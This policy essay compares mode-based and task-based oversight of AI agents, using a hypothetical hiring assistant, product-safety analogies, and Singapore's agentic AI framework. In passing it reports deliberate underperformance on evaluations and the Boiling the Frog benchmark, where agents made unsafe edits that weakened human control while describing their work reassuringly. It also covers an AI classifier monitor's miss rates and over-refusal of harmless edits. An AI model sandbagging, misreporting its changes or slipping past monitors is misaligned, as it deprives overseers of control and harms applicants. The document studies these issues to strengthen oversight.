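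### What the EU's Code of Practice asks of evaluators

The Code's safety chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, combines worst-case tests with tests of expected use. Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations suited to the model and the risk, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Under Appendix 3, evaluators must try to bring out everything the model can do and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms, for example by changing its tools, scaffolding or the computing power it can use on an answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' reported methods with this requirement and gives flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests as an example.

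Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards. Evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, which is a worst-case standard. They must also match the expected context of use, with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. That context includes products the provider plans or is considering, and known products built on similar models if the provider can't rule out a similar use of its own model. If the workplace assistant's developer planned an unattended mode, testing the bare model in chat would not be enough for the systemic risks that mode could affect.

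The Code doesn't require a test of every combination. Its glossary counts the same model with different tools as different versions, but risk assessment generally concentrates on the most advanced versions, those with the fewest safeguards and those in wide use. This is a sensible way to limit the work, but it could miss a rarely used mode with unusual permissions, such as one that only a few companies turn on for hiring.

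Evaluators must also show "external validity", meaning that a result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. They can do this partly by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a vending machine that did well in its developer's offices but badly in a newspaper's, which shows why the documentation should cover the users as well as the tools.

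Appendix 2 contains a rule for comparing models that could also help with comparing modes. A provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if the provider foresees no materially different way for harm to happen, the new model scores no higher on tests of relevant capabilities, and there is no known difference likely to increase the risk materially. Applied to the assistant, the rule would let the provider reuse few test results from chat mode for unattended mode, because sending 200 emails with nobody watching is a new way for harm to happen. The provider could reuse more results between two unattended modes that differ only in their starting time.

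### A test plan for the workplace assistant

The assistant has three modes and four tasks, which makes 12 combinations, not counting different permission settings. A defensible plan would start with full tests of the unattended mode, at its widest permissions, on all four tasks. It would add full tests for ranking in chat mode and for ranking and rejections in approve mode, because the outcome there depends on a recruiter. The other five combinations would get short checks. That makes 7 full tests, compared with 4 under the worst-case shortcut.

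The plan avoids more full tests when the product is larger. Suppose that 10 of the 50 task types in the earlier example involve advice about people, and that two of the less autonomous modes show this advice to a user. The plan would need 50 + (10 × 2) = 70 full tests instead of 600, plus short checks on a sample of the remaining 530. Some of those checks should remove a tool or permission, since the computing lab shows that less access can make things worse.

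| Result | Does it carry over to other modes? | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ranks a fixed set of applications accurately | Mostly, if the model, instructions and documents are the same | A small sample in each mode |
| It refuses dangerous requests in chat | No | The same requests with tools, checking both answers and actions |
| A software block stops permanent deletion | Yes, if every mode uses the same block | Whether the block is on in each mode |
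| Recruiters notice bad rankings | No | Separate trials in chat and approve mode |
| It finishes a long unattended job safely | Only in part | Conversations in chat, and prompts in approve mode |

The trials with recruiters matter most for the applicants. The provider could give each recruiter 200 applications and a ranking with 10 deliberate mistakes, then count how many of the mistakes the recruiter finds at the start and end of the afternoon. It should run the trial separately in each mode, because a recruiter may read a suggestion in chat more carefully than the hundredth approval prompt, or less carefully if chat seems harmless.

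Tests of an unattended mode should use copies of real files and a dummy mail server, and last as long as real jobs. Testers should fill the inbox until the software has to condense its record of the conversation, take the hiring system offline halfway through, and use the off-switch during a batch of emails. If the mode uses several agents, they should test the whole team, because a test of one agent would not reveal whether anyone checks the final list of rejections.

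After release, recruiters should be able to switch between two tested modes without triggering a new test. A new model should mean repeating the whole test plan. Adding or removing a tool, or changing the number of agents or how they share work, calls for new tests in every affected mode. New wording in the instructions needs at least the short checks in all modes, because Cartagena and Teixeira found shifts of up to 57 points. A redesigned approval screen requires repeating only the trials with recruiters.

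A change of default can also require retesting, though the need is less obvious. If an update makes unattended mode the default, the assistant's behavior in each mode stays the same, so most of the results still apply. But the mode's users now include people who never looked at the settings, so the provider should repeat any trial that relied on experienced users. Evidence from real use can also be a reason to retest. If recruiters begin approving 99% of rankings within two seconds, the earlier finding that they catch mistakes is probably out of date.

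The Code offers a good way to make these triggers harder to ignore. Measure 7.2 requires a provider to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. Measure 1.2 adds lighter tests at set points, such as when there is a change in who has access to the model or in what the model can reach. Neither measure specifies how large a change must be to count. According to the European Commission, the Code's signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to apply the Code consistently. That taskforce would be a natural place to agree on whether a new mode counts.

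The provider won't see every change, because an employer can connect its own tools or add its own instructions. The provider could therefore supply the short checks with the assistant, as sample job applications with known answers and a few requests that the assistant should refuse. An administrator who connected a new hiring system could run the checks before the assistant handled real applicants.

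## How do rules for cars, machinery and medical devices treat modes?

Companies sold cars, factory machines and medical devices with several modes or functions long before AI assistants had them. Four questions help compare the rules for these products: what must be approved, what must be tested, what changes when a user switches mode, and who is responsible for harm in each mode.

### Cars: grading the feature in use

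SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, and at Levels 1 and 2 the driver has help but must supervise throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 that person is no longer needed, and at Level 5 the system is no longer limited to certain conditions.

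SAE International assigns levels of driving automation to features, such as automated driving in traffic jams, rather than to whole cars, so the level at any moment depends on which feature is engaged. A car with a Level 2 feature for ordinary roads and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams is at Level 0 when both are off. Warnings and emergency interventions don't affect the level because they don't take over any of the driving for a sustained period.

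An early SAE summary sheet, *Automated driving*, calls SAE's levels of driving automation "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". A legislature that wants a change of mode to have legal consequences therefore has to write its own test. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle isn't travelling autonomously, even if it does all the steering, while someone is monitoring it or its surroundings, ready to intervene immediately.

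An authorisation covers a vehicle, or a type of vehicle, together with its named self-driving features. It must specify how people switch each feature on and off, where and in what circumstances it may run, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take control. If a car has several such features, it must be possible to tell which one is engaged at any moment. An earlier law, the 2018 Act, was less specific. It let the government list vehicles as automated at its own discretion, according to *Automated vehicles* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

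The test is whether the vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally using the feature. The same car could pass on motorways and fail in towns. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, proposes the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. The principles leave out the handover to a person, which other rules will cover. Assessing the handover separately makes sense because a car could drive very well and still hand over badly.

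*At the switch* from automated to human driving, the car may have to issue a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a set time to take control. Anyone who could legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand. The set time must be long enough for them to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely until that time runs out. The car must then alert the user again and handle the situation safely if the user still hasn't responded.

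*Responsibility for harm* moves with control of the vehicle. Under UK legislation, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from how the car drives while the feature is engaged, except for unpaid tolls and where the user leaves the car parked. The user must still be fit and qualified to drive. The immunity ends when the transition period does, unless the car then fails to deal safely with the missed handover.

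The Act also covers the moments after a handover. Suppose the car drifts into the wrong lane and the user takes control a second before a collision. The user is still protected if the offence results from what the car did and the user then drove as well as a careful and competent driver reasonably could. But anyone who claims this immunity must prove they were the user-in-charge at the time, so a record of which feature was engaged could decide the case.

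On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator would be generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems. In both modes, an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the manufacturer or software developer, would be responsible for ensuring the vehicle still passes the self-driving test. The law firm Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* explains that the operator, the self-driving entity or potentially an insurer could be liable for a crash on a journey without a user-in-charge.

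This scheme has not started yet, so nobody knows how well its division of responsibility will work in court. The government can't authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that it would receive the principles for approval in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of that year.

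In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need both a safety case and a safety management system. The regulation therefore covers how the company manages safety as well as how the car drives.

### Machinery: changing the protections with the mode

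EU machinery law focuses more on the switch itself. *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) still applies, but *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is due to replace it in January 2027. Their rules on selecting modes are almost the same.

A factory robot shows why the rule exists. It normally works at full speed behind a guard that keeps people out. A technician adjusting it may need to open the guard and watch the arm move from close by, which would be dangerous at full speed.

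Under the rule, the selected mode must override every other mode except the emergency stop. If the modes need different protective measures or ways of working, the machine must have a selector that can be locked in each position. Each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to only one mode. The manufacturer can replace the selector with another method, such as an access code, that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator.

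The rule is stricter when the machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled. The selector must then do four things at once:

- disable all other modes
- allow dangerous movements only while the operator holds down a control
- allow those movements only in conditions of reduced risk, such as low speed, and prevent hazards from linked sequences of movements
- prevent anyone from setting off a dangerous movement through the machine's sensors, even by accident

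If the manufacturer can't meet all four conditions, the selector has to activate other protective measures that make the working area safe. Choosing the mode therefore removes one protection and adds others at the same time, but a user who switches an AI product to a more autonomous mode often just loses the approval prompts. Claude Code's auto mode is closer to the machinery rule because it adds an AI reviewer.

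The machine has to comply as a whole. Most machines don't need an authority's approval in advance. The manufacturer assesses the design, declares that it meets the requirements and applies the CE mark, although some riskier categories need an outside body. The risk assessment has to cover the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it can't leave out the adjustment mode just because people seldom use it.

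The manufacturer is responsible for the design of every mode, and separate workplace safety laws give the employer duties for training and use. Turning the selector doesn't transfer responsibility for harm the way engaging a self-driving feature does. A technician who uses the adjustment mode as intended remains a user. But under the new regulation, a company that makes a substantial modification, by physical or digital means, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that altered the software so that the robot ran at full speed with the guard open could well fall under this rule, much like the administrator who removes the workplace assistant's approval steps.

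### Medical devices: reviewing the function

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a unit closer to the task, the function. Its nonbinding guidance, *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product, so a product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. Some functions may need FDA review before sale, while others may be exempt, low-risk or outside the legal definition of a medical device.

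The FDA's approval or clearance covers only the function that the agency reviewed. The FDA doesn't review other functions just because they are in the same product, but it may assess how they affect the reviewed one. An approved product can therefore contain features that the agency has never reviewed. The FDA intends to make this clear in its public summary of the decision, though patients are unlikely to read it.

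The manufacturer first has to determine whether another function affects the safety or effectiveness of the one under review, and then whether that effect could be harmful. The guidance suggests checking whether the other function supplies data for a critical calculation, writes to the same memory, shares a screen or slows the processor. In one of its examples, a phone app looks for skin cancer in photos of moles. The FDA doesn't evaluate the phone or its camera, but a poor photo could lead to a misdiagnosis, so the app's maker must provide test results showing that the images are good enough.

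In another example, a cosmetic device delivers energy to the body and has an optional app that sends treatment records to a doctor. The app can't transmit while the device is delivering energy, so the manufacturer doesn't have to include documentation about the app in its application, though it must keep a record of why it found no effect. Separating the two functions in time works much like a machine's mode selector.

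The FDA recommends separating functions as far as possible, for instance by partitioning their code and data, because this makes the reviewed function easier to assess independently. If a harmful interaction is possible, the manufacturer has to account for it when testing the reviewed function. The manufacturer can also ask the FDA to consider a beneficial interaction, but then has to document that too.

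The guidance has no rule about switching between functions, since functions often run at the same time. It deals more with updates. If a manufacturer changes an unreviewed function, it must assess whether the change could significantly affect the reviewed one. If the effect is harmful, the manufacturer may have to submit a new application to the FDA.

Under the guidance, the manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if the information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused or contributed to it, even if the manufacturer isn't sure which function was responsible. The guidance doesn't settle who pays for the injury. AI regulators could usefully copy the reporting rule, because working out whether a model, a mode or a tool caused an incident can take months.

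The guidance predates a change to the FDA's quality rules that took effect in February 2026. The agency considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones and has kept the guidance in place with a note about the change.

### What each approach would mean for the workplace assistant

The table shows how a regulator might apply each approach to the assistant's modes and tasks. The third column is based on the assumption that, of these tasks, only ranking applicants needs review.

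| Question | British rules for cars | EU rules for machinery | US policy on medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is approved? | The assistant, with unattended mode named and limited to stated uses | The whole assistant, usually by the provider's own declaration | Ranking only |
| What is tested? | Whether unattended mode is safe for those uses with nobody watching | Every mode, with the protections that belong to it | Ranking, including any effect of filing or summarising on it |
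| What changes at the switch? | Responsibility, after the recruiter has had time to take over | Protections, such as a delay on emails when unattended mode starts | Nothing, but an update to filing could reopen the review of ranking |
| Who answers for harm? | The recruiter in approve mode, and the provider or a licensed operator in unattended mode | The provider for the design and the employer for the use, in every mode | The provider must report harm, even if it can't tell which function caused it |

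The British approach assigns responsibility most clearly, but it could weaken oversight in an office. A driver who engages an authorised feature hands over a task that the state has judged the car able to do. If a recruiter could avoid blame for unfair rejections by choosing unattended mode, they would have a reason to stop reading applications. Any such immunity should protect only the individual employee. The employer should remain responsible because it chose to use the mode and benefits from the saving.

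The machinery approach is probably the easiest to borrow because it doesn't require a new licensing authority and the provider already controls the software that changes the mode. Switching on unattended mode could automatically delay emails by a day, limit the number of rejections and block permanent deletion, so an employee wouldn't have to turn on each protection separately. But a software selector can fail if its code is faulty, as happened with Cursor's Plan mode.

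The FDA's approach would spare the provider a full review of the filing feature, but only if filing can't affect ranking. That separation is doubtful in an assistant that uses one model and one memory for both. A summary it wrote on Monday might influence how it ranks an applicant on Thursday. If filing moved half of the applications to another folder, the ranking could be wrong even though nobody changed the ranking function. The provider could run the two functions with separate memories and permissions, but customers may be buying the assistant because it can use information from one job in another.

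### The objection to grading whole systems

The best-known criticism of autonomy levels is the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which advised the US Department of Defense to abandon them. Its task force had reviewed many studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful" for designing autonomous systems.

The main objection is that a system doesn't have one level, so a single grade would hide differences within it. A mission involves many functions, some running at the same time, and each can divide the work differently between people and computers. A drone might fly between set points by itself while one person operates its camera and another decides where to send it next. The division can also change between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing.

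The Board also argued that people had misunderstood the origin of the levels. The engineer Thomas Sheridan had devised his scale as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Military planners turned it into a series of stages for developers to work through, then concentrated on what the computer could do and paid too little attention to how people would work with it.

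In the Board's view, this led to designs that coped badly with surprises and needed extra staff to fill the gaps. It cited as one sign of strain the 170 people who commonly supported a single unmanned aircraft patrol, after demand had grown well beyond what planners expected. The levels didn't cause all of that growth, but the figure shows that the word "unmanned" is a poor guide to how many people a system needs.

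The Board proposed looking at each design in three ways: who makes which decisions, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how the division of work changes during a mission; and what the designers give up for more autonomy. For example, software that excels at expected missions may adapt poorly to unexpected ones.

This objection counts against giving the workplace assistant one grade, and to a lesser extent against grading its modes. The assistant might be tidying files unattended (L5) while a batch of emails waits for a recruiter's approval (L4). J3016 largely avoids the problem because the features it covers all do one job, driving, and the level depends on the feature in use.

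But the Board was writing mainly for people who design and commission systems, and buyers and regulators need less detail. Someone choosing a car wants to know whether they will have to watch the road. The British Act has two labels for this, depending on whether the feature needs a user-in-charge, and they help determine who is responsible for the journey. A framework with three views and many trade-offs could not do this so easily. People may also struggle to agree on such a framework, since the research organisation CNA (2017) found that the American military still lacked a universally agreed one for autonomy five years after the Board wrote.

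Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reports that Tesla has renamed its "FSD" (Full Self-Driving) system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, which could help it win approval there. The new name doesn't make the car any safer, but it gives buyers a better idea of their own role. Labels seem most useful to me when they describe one mode and tell people what they still have to do. The Board's criticism applies much more strongly to a label that covers everything a product can do.

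### Where the comparison with AI products breaks

Driving is a single task, and engineers can describe where a feature should work using conditions such as road type, speed and weather. They call these conditions the feature's operational design domain. Simmons Wavelength's summary *Level of Driving Automation* says a Level 3 system must detect when it is about to leave this domain and prompt the user to take over in good time. The British draft principles similarly require vehicles to drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for.

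A general assistant has no such domain unless somebody creates one. Its provider can restrict it to certain folders or to 20 emails a day, but can't list every request that employees might make. The assistant also can't reliably detect when its work has moved beyond familiar tasks, for example when a backlog it is told to clear includes job applications. The new machinery regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their "defined task and movement space". That requirement is reasonable for a robot arm, but people buy a general assistant because its tasks aren't defined.

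Cars also have few modes, and the manufacturer decides what they are. Software updates can change them, which is one reason the British scheme continues to regulate vehicles after authorisation. But a driver can't ordinarily add a self-driving feature, whereas an employer can connect an AI assistant to a new hiring system in an afternoon and change what all its modes can do.

Car regulators also have a human standard to start from. According to the UK government, two of its agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. No exam covers everything an office worker might do. A regulator could perhaps devise one for a single job, such as ranking applicants, but passing it would be no evidence that an AI assistant could safely reorganise a company's files.

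Harm is also harder to detect in hiring. A crash usually leaves damage, witnesses and an insurance claim, but an applicant whom the assistant wrongly rejects may never suspect a mistake. A duty to report known harm would therefore uncover fewer cases in hiring than in medicine. A recruiter who ignores an approval prompt also risks very little, whereas a driver who ignores a demand to take over may be injured.

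In one respect, the assistant should be easier to regulate than a car, because it can usually stop before the next email and wait for someone to take control, while a car on a motorway has to keep driving. Providers therefore have less excuse for a bad handover. They would still have to plan for jobs that are dangerous to interrupt, such as moving records from one system to another. They would also need a longer transition period than the seconds a car allows, perhaps a whole weekend, because nobody may be at work when the assistant asks for help.

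## Can oversight attach to each task or action?

Nobody can list in advance everything employees will ask a general assistant to do, but software can rate each request as it arrives. Under this approach, someone describes the task and judges how much harm a mistake could do. The software then allows the work, requires a person's approval or blocks it. It can repeat the check before each action.

### Rating a task

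The rating usually depends on severity (how much harm a mistake would do), reversibility (whether anyone can undo it) and reach (how many people, files or systems it could affect). The company with the workplace assistant might rate some of its work like this:

| Work | Severity | Reversible? | Reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move backed-up files to new folders | Low | Yes | One team | Allow and log |
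| Permanently delete old contracts | High | No | The whole company | Ask, showing the list of files |
| Enter a ranking in the hiring system | High | Yes, until someone acts on it | Every applicant | Ask |
| Choose 150 applicants to reject and email them | High | No | 150 people | Refuse |

The company also has to decide how to combine the ratings. If it averaged them, a low rating for reach could offset a high rating for permanence, and deleting the only copy of one employee's contract would look like a moderate risk. Asking for approval whenever any rating is high is safer but produces more prompts.

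The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent that Dayos, a business software company, uses for its own IT help desk. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent resolves these with the employee who asked, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems. The case study gives no error rates, so it is better evidence that a company can run such a scheme than that the scheme prevents harm.

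Few products documented checks like these at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that three developer tools among the 30 agents in their index required confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five products offered a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live. These groups may overlap, and some products may have had undocumented checks. Asking about payments probably wastes less of the user's attention than asking about file edits, because payments nearly always matter and most file edits don't.

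### What Singapore asks for

Singapore launched the first version of its framework on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 followed in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they build or buy them.

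IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. Autonomy affects likelihood, because an agent that uses its own judgement at every step is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure. The scope and reversibility of the agent's actions affect impact. For the workplace assistant, unattended mode would therefore make a mistake more likely, while how much the mistake mattered would depend on whether the task was rejecting applicants or filing.

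IMDA considers continuous human oversight of everything agents do impractical at scale. It recommends requiring approval at a few significant points instead:

- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
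- actions on which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a set amount

This list would require approval for the assistant's rejection emails and permanent deletions, but not for ordinary filing. Read literally, it would also require approval for every interview reminder, since a reminder is a communication. A company would have to use the severity rating to exclude trivial messages.

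Under the framework, the approval request should also be short and make the risk clear. For a complicated job, letting the supervisor edit the agent's plan may be more useful than only letting them accept or reject it. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason for approving or rejecting it. If the supervisor is unreachable, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the software should deny the action by default. For example, if an assistant was ready to send the rejection emails at three in the morning, they would stay unsent until someone came to work.

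Modes still matter in this scheme. IMDA suggests that adjusting an agent's autonomy may call for a full governance review, while a small change to its instructions may need only a light one.

Two companies in the framework's case studies place human checks differently. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, has people make the decisions at the shortlist and final selection. It shows recruiters the reasons for each ranking and trains them to expect mistakes about unusual careers. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, bases its checks on the type of action. Reading a file needs no approval, editing one needs approval that lasts for the session, and approval to run a command can last permanently for that project or command. CodeBuddy can still ask for approval again if a later command looks suspicious.

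X0PA's approach would protect job applicants better, because its checks come where their chances are at stake. Tencent's is easier to apply to new work, because the software can detect a file edit regardless of its purpose.

### Where does a task end?

An action has a fairly clear beginning and end, unlike a task, but may reveal little about the task's purpose. Dayos puts "access requests" in its lowest tier and "permission modifications" in its highest, yet an employee who asks for access to a folder is usually asking someone to change a permission. Dayos can settle such cases in advance because its help desk receives a limited range of requests, an advantage a general assistant doesn't have.

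Suppose a manager asks the assistant to prepare for Monday's hiring meeting. It copies qualifications into a spreadsheet, sorts the rows and moves the bottom 150 applications to an archive folder. Together these steps determine which applicants the meeting will consider, though each looks like clerical work on its own. This can happen unintentionally, but a company could also divide its work this way to avoid approvals. The European Commission's draft guidelines address this problem for classification by assessing linked components together. A regulator has the time and documents to do that, but the software has to detect the connection while the work is under way.

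Rating each action separately also understates how many people are affected. One rejection email affects one applicant, so an assistant that rates each email on its own will never detect that it has rejected 150 people. It would help to keep a running total across tasks, so that the assistant could stop after the tenth rejection in a day and show the recruiter everyone affected so far.

The *Boiling the Frog* benchmark tests a related weakness. Bisconti and colleagues wrote 157 chains of requests for an AI agent that could list, read and write files in a simulated office. Most chains start with ordinary editing and later include a request that would make a file unsafe, for example by falsifying a training record or removing a safeguard. Files persist between requests. The researchers scored the file the agent left behind, not its reply, because an agent can make a dangerous change and still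 describe its work reassuringly.

Across nine models, the agent produced the unsafe file in 44.4% of 1,403 scored cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. In loss-of-control scenarios, where the unsafe change weakened human control over an AI system, the average across models was 93.3%, though the published percentages imply only about ten such scenarios. The benchmark also included harmless chains set in sensitive workplaces, and the models refused only 5 of 1,020 requests in them, so the models with low rates were not simply refusing anything that sounded risky.

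The result weakens the case for ratings based on the type of action, because a permission system that recognises only "write to a file" treats correcting a typing error and falsifying a training record as the same action. The benchmark is weaker evidence about splitting a task into harmless parts, because the dangerous change usually comes in one identifiable request. Unsafe requests also succeeded when they came first, though less often. Those chains used different scenarios, so the gradual build-up may not explain the difference. None of the nine models is among the strongest now available. The benchmark also has no human approver, so its figures measure how often a bad edit would reach an approver, not how often the approver would accept it.

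Refusing more often isn't a complete answer. When Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 Codex in a different harness, its rate of unsafe changes fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but it also made hardly any of the harmless edits. A company would probably replace such an assistant with a less cautious one.

Anthropic tries to judge actions in context. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit them inside the project without review, and a classifier model reviews most other actions. The classifier treats a chain of linked commands as one action and compares it with what the user asked for. If a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent starts deleting the shared copies, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. It also checks work that one agent hands to another, since the second agent would otherwise treat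 the handover as the user's own request.

This works much better than judging commands by type, but the boundary problem remains. In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as covered by the user's request. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks differ too much from the original 52 actions to show how far the 17% miss rate has improved.

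### How much does an approval step catch?

Approval requests provide oversight only if people read them. Anthropic reported in its first account of auto mode that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Suppose the workplace assistant proposes 200 actions, of which 2 (1%) are wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject those 2 and approve 99% of the actions, while a reviewer who didn't look at any of them could approve 100%. When errors are this rare, the approval rate barely distinguishes a careful reviewer from a careless one.

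The share of errors that the reviewer catches is much more informative. If the assistant makes N actions with error rate p, and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, the average number that get through is N × p × (1 − c). For this invented case:

| Share of errors caught | Errors that get through, on average | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 63% |
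| A tenth | 200 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 84% |
| None, because nobody reviews | 200 × 0.01 × 1 = 2.0 | 87% |

The last column assumes that errors occur independently. A reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors answers 200 prompts to prevent 0.2 errors, so the company bears nearly all the inconvenience of human approval and gets very little protection. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. That rate would leave about 1.7 errors here, although a recruiter checking rankings might do better or worse than a tester checking code.

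People may pay more attention when asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections surely reflect a preference for a different design rather than concern about harm. But they suggest that people read a plan before answering, which supports asking for approval once for a whole task when its steps are predictable.

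The company could also have the recruiter review only the actions that matter most. Suppose 180 of the 200 actions move backed-up files and 20 send emails to applicants, with the same 1% error rate for both. If a tired recruiter reviews all 200 and catches a tenth of the errors, 1.62 filing errors and 0.18 email errors get through. If the recruiter reviews only the emails and catches half the errors in them, 1.8 filing errors and 0.1 email errors get through. The total rises slightly, from 1.8 to 1.9, but email errors, which nobody can undo, fall by almost half.

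Automatic review can help with the rest, but only for errors it can recognise. Auto mode's block rules cover dangers such as destroying data, leaking it or weakening security. A wrong but politely worded rejection does none of these. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Rules that reward an approval step

Some rules treat a mode as safer merely because a person must approve its actions. Zheng and colleagues' A3 grade, for example, accepts either human approval or a backup. Under such a rule, an employer whose reviewers catch half the errors gets the same credit as one whose reviewers catch a tenth. For filing, a tested backup that could reverse nine mistakes in ten would leave 0.2 lasting errors, compared with 1.8 for the inattentive reviewer. Approval and reversal deserve equal credit only if they work about equally well.

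Unconditional credit could even make oversight worse. If a provider earned a lower risk grade for each type of action it asked people to approve, it would have a reason to add prompts, and every extra prompt would make people less likely to read the next one. The provider could then cite the number of approvals as proof of careful supervision.

A better rule would give credit for the share of errors that reviewers catch. Measuring that share requires planting known errors, such as the deliberately bad rankings a provider might use in trials before release. The employer could run the same test during normal work, telling recruiters that it sometimes inserts test cases and removing the cases before anyone acts on them. If the catch rate fell below an agreed level, the approve mode would lose its credit, and the company would have to reduce the number of prompts, add a delay or take the task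 away from the assistant.

IMDA suggests indicators that are easier to collect. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change an action, how long they take to respond, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from the others'. Response times are probably the most useful for finding obvious neglect, since nobody can assess a job application in two seconds. But a recruiter can leave a prompt open during lunch and then approve it unread, and a low rejection rate may mean that the assistant works well. These figures can justify an investigation, but a regulator shouldn't accept them as proof that review is effective.

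### Duties on the procedure and its records

A regulator can't examine every task either. If 1,000 employers each ran 200 actions a night, an inspector who spent one minute on each action would need more than 3,300 hours to check one night's work. So legal duties would have to apply to the procedure that rates tasks and the records it produces.

The procedure would specify who assigns the ratings, which results require approval, who may change them, and what happens when the software can't classify a request. For each task, a useful record would include the original request, its rating, the actions taken, what the reviewer saw and decided, and how long the review took. IMDA recommends audit trails that nobody can delete, and says organisations should record whether an agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular person. That distinction would matter if a recruiter denied having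 asked the assistant to reject anyone.

An inspector could then work from samples. As with test runs, finding no errors in about 300 randomly chosen actions would be good evidence of an error rate below 1%. Severe errors may be much rarer, so the sample should also include extra actions with the highest risk ratings. It should also include tasks rated just below the approval threshold, because slightly understating a risk there saves a company the most effort.

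Many products may not keep good enough records for this. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces of actions in 10 of the 30 products they studied and only summarised reasoning in another 6. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. A product might keep fuller logs than its public documents describe, but an employer should check before buying it. The logs would also contain applicants' personal information, so a duty to keep records would need limits on who can read them and for how long.

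A company can keep good records and still rate a task's risk too low. It could classify rejections of job applicants as routine correspondence, follow its procedure perfectly and never ask a recruiter about any of them. Regulators would need the power to challenge ratings, and might set a few themselves, for example by requiring human review before an assistant rejects an applicant. For other tasks, the provider could supply default ratings that employers may tighten freely but loosen only with a recorded reason. A 50-person company could then use the assistant without writing its own risk procedure, and an inspector could start with the defaults the company had loosened.
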